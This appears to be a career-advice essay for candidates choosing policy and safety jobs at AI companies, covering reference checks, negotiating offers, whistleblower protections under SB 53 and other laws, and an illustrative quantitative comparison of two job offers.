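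If a manager doesn't give a specific example of the job's influence, that should count for less at a secretive company. To use invented figures, suppose a candidate thinks there is a 30% chance that a job has real influence. At an open company, 70% of managers might give an example if the job has influence, and 20% if it doesn't, since some people can make a good story out of very little. Hearing an example raises her estimate to 60%, and hearing none lowers it to about 14%. At a secretive company, the shares of managers giving an example might be 40% and 10%, so hearing none lowers her estimate only to about 22%. But a manager who won't discuss even a two-year-old decision about a public product is probably not just protecting secrets.

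### Choosing references

Recruiters tend to suggest people who are happy with the company, so a candidate should choose at least two references herself. Four people are especially worth finding.

The person who last held the job knows what happened to her advice and whether the advert describes the work she did. If she has moved to another team, she may be polite about her old manager, but she can say when she heard about launches. If the post is new, the candidate can look for whoever did the work informally before.

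A product manager who was told no by the safety team is a useful reference because he can describe what he did next. The refusal had real influence if he changed the product, but not if he went to his vice-president and launched on the planned date. Few candidates think of calling him, and he has no reason to exaggerate the team's power.

A peer on another team, such as legal or security, attends some of the same launch meetings but doesn't depend on the hiring manager for a promotion. This person can say whether people wait for the safety team's view or move on to the next item.

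The best former employee to ask is often someone who left six months to a year ago for an ordinary reason, such as moving to another city. They are less likely to be in a dispute with the company, and their knowledge is still fairly recent.

The candidate must avoid getting the people she speaks to into trouble. She should ask the recruiter to arrange or approve calls with current staff, even though they may then be more guarded. Former staff still have confidentiality duties, so she should contact them at a personal address and tell them at the start that she doesn't want anything confidential. She shouldn't ask for documents or screenshots, or suggest an app with disappearing messages. If someone begins to describe an unreleased model, she should stop them. This also protects her, especially if she might end up working for a rival.

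Questions about people and procedure are safer than questions about models. A candidate might ask, "Did you usually hear about launches in time to change them?" or "What would you tell a friend to get in writing before taking this job?" She can then give more weight to answers from people who were closer to the decision.

### Bargaining power after an offer

A candidate has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and accepting it. *Potential employees have a unique lever*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an anonymous employee of an AI company, argues that she can use this power to influence the hiring company's approach to safety. The writer suggests a polite call in which she thanks the company and explains that a few changes would make the decision easy. The sample requests are ambitious: a larger alignment team, independent audits, and an empowered, independent board.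 The writer also suggests that she tell the recruiter which concern put her off if she declines, and publicly praise what the company does well if she accepts.

The argument is plausible because a recruiter who loses a candidate has to explain why, and if enough candidates give the same reason, an executive may hear it. Dario Amodei seems to believe something similar, since he has asked people who join Anthropic for its responsible practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so.

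The evidence is thin, though. The writer has seen people with offers win concessions and has heard recruiters say that such requests affect strategy, but calls this "anecdata" and doesn't say what the concessions were. The post's public example is Google, which changed its sexual harassment rules and didn't renew a Pentagon contract after mass pushback from employees. A commenter also cites the influence of progressive staff at the New York Times and in Democratic politicians' offices. All of them were already employees, and many pushed in the same direction, whereas a lone candidate can only turn down a job.

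OpenAI dropped its old exit agreements in response to media coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), and not because candidates had bargained. I know of no public case in which someone with a job offer changed an AI company's safety policy.

The argument is weaker still for most non-research candidates. It relies on companies competing for machine learning talent, and the post advises readers to become world-class researchers or engineers because companies will then care most about their values. A policy manager may be one of several good finalists. But 80,000 Hours lists designing and running policies for safe release among the jobs that can be very hard to fill, because they take a lot of skill and a thorough understanding of the risks. Someone who knows both policy and cybersecurity probably has more room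 to bargain than a generalist programme manager, as Anthropic's salaries for those jobs suggest. The candidate can also judge her bargaining position from what she learned about why the job is open. Her refusal would set the company back if the job has been vacant for seven months, but not if the company has two other finalists and began looking three weeks ago.

A candidate is more likely to succeed with requests about her own job than with requests to change how the company is governed. Making the board more independent requires the agreement of directors and perhaps shareholders, while adding a sentence about launch reviews to her offer letter may need only her manager and a company lawyer to agree. She can also learn from a refusal. If a manager said in the interview that the person in this job attends every launch review but won't repeat it in an email, the candidate should lower her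 estimate of the job's influence.

The post's writer has never heard of a company withdrawing an offer over safety requests but can't guarantee that it won't happen, and advises waiting for the offer before making any requests. That experience may come mostly from researchers. A non-research candidate could reduce the risk by making only two or three requests and phrasing them as questions.

### What to get in writing

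American employers can usually change a person's duties or manager at short notice, so a reporting line in an offer letter is more a description than a guarantee. A reorganisation is most likely to weaken the terms about influence. Terms about money and the freedom to speak are more durable because they don't depend on who runs which team.

| Term | What to ask for | What it is worth after a reorganisation |
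|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The manager's title, and notice of any change | Little, unless a change lets her leave on good terms |
| Scope | Two or three sentences on which decisions the job covers | Some, because a new manager has a text to start from |
| Access to launch reviews | Test results and a place in the review | A good deal if the company's launch procedure names the job; little if only her letter does |
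| Escalation to the board | A named committee she can approach without a manager's permission | A great deal if the board adopted the rule; little if her manager merely promised it |
| Exit terms | No duty to sign anything new on leaving, and freedom to criticise without revealing secrets | Nearly all its value |
| Shares | Vesting dates, and a statement that the company can't cancel vested shares | Nearly all its value, though the share price may fall |

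The candidate can make a promise about influence last longer by getting it into a document that other people use. Suppose her offer letter gives her access to launch reviews, and then her manager leaves. His replacement may never read the letter. But if the launch procedure lists her role, "product policy manager", among the people who must see the test results, someone has to edit the procedure to leave her out.

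She could instead ask for, say, the right to leave with four months' pay if the company moves the job out of launch review within 18 months. A senior hire might get this, but an enforcement analyst probably won't. The analyst can still email her manager a description of the job as she understands it and ask him to correct any mistakes. A later manager can ignore the email, but the company will find it harder to claim that the job was never meant to include launch review.

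Share terms affect how easily a new employee can leave. Suppose she has $400,000 in shares that vest over four years, with nothing until the end of the first year. If the company dissolves her team after ten months, she would have to stay two more months in a job that has lost its purpose to receive the first $100,000. She could ask for monthly vesting from the start. 80,000 Hours points out that high pay can make people stay longer than they think they should, and that governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone who still has a stake in an AI company. So she should also find out when she could sell her shares.

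A signing bonus needs similar care if she would have to repay it after leaving early. California's AB 692, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain contracts with workers, according to Faegre Drinker's *New California Laws for 2026 and Beyond* (2025). An employment lawyer can check whether the law affects a repayment clause and read the exit and share terms at the same time.

### What California's whistleblower law protects

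California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives staff at frontier AI companies some protection that a company can't remove by reorganising. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law treats two groups of staff differently. Any employee may report a violation of the law, which now includes several safety failures. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

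"Covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. They are the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and killing or injuring someone. The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

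- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

These definitions exclude much of what policy and safeguards staff deal with. A cyber enforcement analyst mostly investigates people who use a model to hack. LawAI interprets the law as excluding attacks directed by a human, however large, so even her most alarming case might not count as a catastrophic risk. A product policy manager who opposes an erotic chatbot isn't reporting a catastrophic risk either, though she could report a launch that broke a law.

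A launch reviewer or the programme manager for a safety framework is more likely to count as a covered employee, but the boundary is unclear, and a court may have to draw it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who is eligible. Contractors have no protection under the law, so a candidate should notice if the company offers to hire her as one.

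What an employee can report also depends on the framework's wording. Any employee can report the company for skipping a review that the framework requires before release. But if the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk after hearing objections, an employee can't report the chief executive merely for doing so.

#### Where a report can go

The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects a covered employee who goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. It doesn't explicitly protect going to a journalist or posting online, even in an emergency. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" necessarily includes members of Congress.

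Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. A covered employee at such a company therefore has a legal route to the board even if her contract doesn't mention one. But a report made in early January might not reach the directors until the end of March, and the channel is for catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, so it won't help her get two more weeks of testing.

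An anonymous report may not stay anonymous, because only a few people may know enough to have written it, and the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the writer. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she must have reasonable cause for her belief to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sincerely raises a poorly supported concern could therefore lack that protection.

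#### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden this way helps her substantially, because retaliation is almost impossible to prove, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. A court can also issue a temporary order to protect her while the case continues, and award her legal fees if she wins.

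A lawsuit over retaliation is a more serious threat to a company than the official fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

Companies must give covered employees clear notice of these rights. Before signing, a candidate can ask for a copy of the notice and ask the recruiter to confirm in writing that the company treats her job as covered. She should also ask whether the company considers itself a large frontier developer. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only one, OpenAI, but there are probably more now.

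### Protection elsewhere

According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it includes contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that the state's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for people who work in AI. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents, so staff will also be able to report violations of those requirements.

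The EU's AI Act applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and national law sets the details. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike SB 53, also protects whistleblowers' family members, which could matter to a couple who both work for AI companies.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, without SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector* explains that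 someone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and that no employment agreement could waive these rights.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not settled that bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Another pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to its co-author's office (cited in Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Anyone who signs an offer this winter should check the law again before relying on it to make a report.

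## Comparing two job offers with numbers

After the interviews and reference calls, a candidate may know that one job is more senior and the other comes with the power to delay a launch, but not which matters more. She can compare them by guessing a few quantities for each job and multiplying them. All the numbers in the two offers below are invented to show the method, and she would need to replace them with her own.

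Some evidence suggests that judging the parts of a choice separately helps. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to make career decisions*, the University of Texas had to admit 50 medical students in 1979 that it had rejected after interviews, and five years later they had done as well as the rest of the class. Interviewers predict performance better when they rate each applicant on a short list of traits, and 80,000 Hours expects the same approach to help people choose between jobs. This evidence doesn't show that multiplying guesses gives the right answer. The calculation is most useful for showing which guess the choice depends on.

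### The formula

Decisions changed per year = decisions × chance of being consulted in time × chance of judging differently from a replacement × chance of being heeded

Each chance assumes the earlier conditions are met. The last one, for example, is the chance that executives act on her advice when she has heard in time and would advise something different from the runner-up. A manager's estimate that the company follows 80% of its reviewer's advice is a different figure, because anyone in the job would have given most of that advice.

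Offer A is a senior job as head of policy, but the company usually consults its head of policy late. Offer B is a mid-level job as a launch reviewer, and every launch needs the reviewer's sign-off.

| | Offer A: head of policy | Offer B: launch reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of being consulted in time | 25% | 90% |
| Chance of judging differently from a replacement | 20% | 15% |
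| Chance of being heeded | 10% | 30% |
| Decisions changed per year | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Each year, the head of policy hears about three of the 12 launches in time. Her advice differs from what her replacement would have said on 0.6 of them, or three every five years, and executives follow her advice in a tenth of those cases. At that rate, she changes one launch in about 17 years. The reviewer hears about nearly 11 launches a year in time, gives different advice than her replacement would on 1.6 of them, and changes about one launch every two years.

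The reviewer is less likely than the head of policy to judge differently from the runner-up, because much of her work follows a checklist that the runner-up would also follow. She is more likely to be heeded, because someone senior has to take responsibility for overriding her. Her chance of making a difference is about 4% per launch, close to the starting estimate of 4.5% that fits the record of such jobs, while the head of policy's chance is 0.5%.

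The chance of judging differently is the hardest figure to guess, partly because the job may stay empty if the top candidate declines. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her.

The answer can change the estimate a lot. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the reviewer's job would otherwise stay empty, and that half of her objections would then go unraised. Her chance of making a difference to the advice is then 22% (0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50%), and the estimate for offer B rises from 0.49 to 0.71 decisions a year.

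### How long each job lasts

A job with a lot of influence may not exist for long. The simplest way to allow for this is to assume a constant risk that the company dissolves the post. If such posts last T years on average, the chance that one still exists after t years is e^(−t/T). Adding up that chance over three years gives the expected working time:

Expected years of work = T(1 − e^(−3/T))

Suppose the post in offer A lasts four years on average and the one in offer B lasts 16 months (1.33 years). The table shows how much of each year she can expect to work in each post.

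| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total | Decisions changed in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A (T = 4) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 2.11 | 0.13 |
| Offer B (T = 1.33) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.19 | 0.58 |

Offer B is still well ahead, though its lead has shrunk from about eight times to between four and five times. Neither job is likely to change much. If the decisions are independent, the reviewer has a little under a 40% chance of changing at least one launch in three years, and the head of policy has about a 12% chance.

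The figure of sixteen months for offer B is pessimistic, since it is how long OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted. The formula also assigns zero value to any time after the post ends, which is too low if the company moves her to another job with some influence.

It can also be unclear when a post has ended, as in the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team. For offer B, the candidate should count the time until launches no longer need her sign-off, whether or not the team keeps its name.

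The risk probably also changes over time. It may rise sharply when the executive who created the post leaves. Twelve executives left OpenAI between January and mid-August 2026, according to a Business Insider count that TNW cites.

A candidate might also think that influence now matters more than influence in two years. 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon", though it doesn't explain why. If she counts only the first year, offer B's lead grows to more than sixfold, because most of its expected working time comes early.

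### When some decisions matter more

So far every decision has counted equally, but delaying a dangerous model matters more than rewording a warning. The candidate can account for this by multiplying each total by the average importance of the decisions in that job. Offer A then scores higher than offer B if its decisions are on average more than 4.6 times as important as offer B's (0.58 ÷ 0.13, calculated from the unrounded totals).

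One huge decision a year is unlikely to be enough. If 11 of the head of policy's 12 launches are as important as the reviewer's, the twelfth has to be about 44 times as important. Executives are also less likely to give way on a launch that important. If the chance that they heed her on it is 5% instead of 10%, the launch has to be about 88 times as important.

Offer A compares better if the candidate also counts decisions that only a head of policy would affect. Perhaps the company decides twice a year whether to support an important safety bill. The head of policy might have an 80% chance of being consulted in time, a 20% chance of judging differently and a 30% chance of having her advice followed, since policy is her subject. That adds about 0.1 changed decisions a year, or 0.2 over her expected time in the job. Offer A then wins if each of these decisions is a little over twice as important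 as a launch. This seems quite possible, because a law can bind every developer.

### Updating on what she learns

The reviewer's 30% chance of being heeded is an average over jobs with and without real influence. Suppose a quarter of these jobs are strong, with executives acting on 75% of the reviewer's distinctive objections, and the rest are weak, with executives acting on 15%. The average is then 30% (0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15%).

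The candidate then learns that the company delayed a launch last year because the reviewer asked it to, and two independent references confirm this. She thinks she would hear such an account about 40% of strong posts and 10% of weak ones, so she is four times as likely to hear it if the post is strong.

Among 400 jobs like this one, 100 would be strong and 300 weak. She would hear such a story for 40 of the strong jobs and 30 of the weak ones. Her job is among those 70, so the chance that it is strong has risen from 25% to 57% (40 out of 70).

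Next she learns that the last reviewer left within a year and nobody will explain why. She expects this at 30% of strong posts and 50% of weak ones, so it is 0.6 times as likely at a strong post as at a weak one. Of the 70 posts, 12 strong ones and 15 weak ones remain, so the chance that the post is strong falls to 44%. The exit is fairly weak evidence because people also leave good jobs abruptly for private reasons.

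At 44%, the reviewer's chance of being heeded is about 42%, and offer B's three-year total rises from 0.58 to 0.80 decisions. The exit may also be a reason to expect the job to end sooner. If the job lasts one year on average instead of 16 months, the total falls to 0.64.

#### Counting the same signal twice

The two references make the candidate confident that the company held the launch, but they count only once in her estimate, just as accounts that share a source would. If she multiplied the odds by four for each reference, her estimate would rise to 84%.

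She can also count bad news twice. A former colleague might tell her that turnover on the team is high, but be referring only to the reviewer whose departure she has already counted. If she multiplied her odds by 0.6 again, her estimate would fall from 44% to 32%, though she had learned nothing new.

She can avoid this by asking how surprising the second fact would be if she already knew the first. The held launch and the reviewer's exit could also be connected. If the reviewer left because executives resented the delay, the held launch is much weaker evidence that they would accept another one.

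### Which guesses change the ranking

80,000 Hours advises people comparing options to ask what information could most change their ranking, and which of it would be easiest to get. The table shows how much each guess would have to change, if the others stayed the same, for offer A to come out ahead on launches alone. It uses the figures from before the held launch and the exit.

| Guess | Change in offer A | Change in offer B |
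|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | From 12 to 55 | From 12 to fewer than 3 |
| Consulted in time | Even 100% isn't enough | From 90% to below 20% |
| Judging differently | From 20% to above 91% | From 15% to about 3% |
| Being heeded | From 10% to above 46% | From 30% to below 7% |
| Average life of the post | Even a permanent post isn't enough | From 16 months to about 3 |

The candidate therefore needn't spend much time working out how long each post will last. Offer B is still better even if she knows the post is weak, because executives would still act on 15% of the reviewer's distinctive objections. But a required sign-off can become a formality, and offer A is better if executives override refusals nearly every time. She should use her last reference call to ask what happened the last time a reviewer refused to sign.

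Smaller errors can also combine to erase a lead of four or five times. The two offers are equal if the reviewer would differ from the runner-up on only 5% of launches and executives would heed her 20% of the time, and both guesses are plausible.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out what the candidate would gain for her later career. 80,000 Hours thinks skills, contacts and credentials can matter more than direct impact for someone early in a career, because a junior employee has little direct impact and many years to use what she learns. A reviewer who changes no launches may still learn how companies test their models, which would be useful in a later government job. A head of policy gains contacts among officials. Each job would also show the candidate whether she is good at that sort of work.

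The formula also doesn't subtract any harm she does by helping the company. 80,000 Hours argues that most jobs at frontier companies speed up the development of dangerous systems and so leave less time to make them safe. It thinks this applies less to jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, some of which may even slow development down. One counterargument is that slowing down now could make later progress more sudden, because the supply of computing power would keep growing in the meantime. 80,000 Hours still thinks that avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress is a reasonable rule, though one with exceptions.

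Offer A raises a more specific worry. 80,000 Hours points out that governance staff help companies shape the rules that will bind those companies and their competitors. A persuasive head of policy could end up weakening a good law. If the candidate thinks either job does yearly harm equal to undoing a twentieth of a good decision, that harm cancels more than four-fifths of offer A's benefit from influencing launches, but only about a tenth of offer B's.

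The most important thing missing from the comparison may be another job. 80,000 Hours says people often make the mistake of comparing only the options they already have. It cites a study of 317 strategic decisions in which managers were less disappointed with their choices when they had considered more than one alternative. Someone with two offers from AI companies could also consider the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and think tanks such as RAND.

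Government bodies can't match the companies' pay and find it harder to recruit, so the runner-up for a job there may be much weaker. An invented offer C, at a government institute, might involve four decisions a year, with an 80% chance of being consulted in time, a 40% chance of judging differently and a 25% chance of being heeded. That gives 0.32 decisions a year. If the post lasts three years on average, the three-year total is 0.61, slightly more than offer B had before she learned of the held launch.

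80,000 Hours suggests waiting a few days after making a first choice and trying to work out the cause of any remaining unease, rather than simply taking the option with the highest score. For example, if the candidate is uneasy because the hiring manager seemed evasive, she may have overestimated how likely the company is to act on her advice.

### Re-checks after joining

After starting the job, the candidate can replace some of her guesses with facts. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends reviewing a career plan every 6 to 24 months, or committing to reconsider it if a stated result hasn't happened by a certain date. A launch reviewer can review her plan sooner, because at 12 launches a year she will see about three in her first 90 days.

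She should write down before her first day which results would make her change role or leave. Otherwise she may decide, after each disappointment, that it wasn't important. For offer B, her list might look like this:

| When | Result | What she will do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | She heard about two of the first three launches too late to change them | Ask for a change in the procedure, and for another role if her manager refuses |
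| First contested launch | The company launched without her sign-off, and nobody senior took responsibility for overriding her | Start looking for another job |
| One year | Executives have rejected at least three objections that a replacement wouldn't have raised, and accepted none | Leave |
| One year | She hasn't raised any objection that a replacement wouldn't have raised | Move to a job where she would add more |

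The 90-day result is informative because, if she is right that she has a 90% chance of being consulted in time, there is only about a 3% chance that she would hear too late about two or more of three launches. The same check is much less useful for offer A because, if her 25% guess is right, there is already about a 42% chance that the head of policy would hear about none of the three in time.

She expected to lose most arguments, so losing the first one isn't a reason to leave. Her sign-off still has some force if a vice-president wrote down why he was overriding her and accepted responsibility for the launch. If the launch simply went ahead, her sign-off has become a formality.

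After a year, she should count her rejected objections as well as the launches she changed. Even a strong post would go a year without a changed launch about 28% of the time, compared with 78% for a weak one. If she started with a 44% chance that the post was strong, a year with no changes should lower her estimate to about 22%. Three rejected objections are much stronger evidence, because executives would reject three in a row less than 2% of the time in a strong post and about 61% of the time in a weak one. That would lower her estimate from 44% to about 2%. She should therefore keep a dated list of her objections and the replies, stored wherever the company's confidentiality rules allow.

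A list like this can still become a formality. The blogger lovkush recalls suggesting to an Anthropic researcher at a party that staff should publish what would make them leave. The researcher replied that people would copy and paste a meaningless statement. They ended up discussing a private conversation with an outsider every six months instead, which the researcher found harder to object to. A friend with no stake in the company could keep a copy of the candidate's list and ask about it on the agreed dates, without needing to hear anything confidential.

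None of this helps if she can't afford to leave. 80,000 Hours advises people at these companies to avoid financial or psychological situations that would make it very hard to switch jobs, and to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. It also recommends having a "Plan Z", a temporary way to pay the bills if everything else fails. For a launch reviewer, this could mean keeping six months' expenses in cash rather than company shares, and renting a flat she could still afford on a think tank salary.
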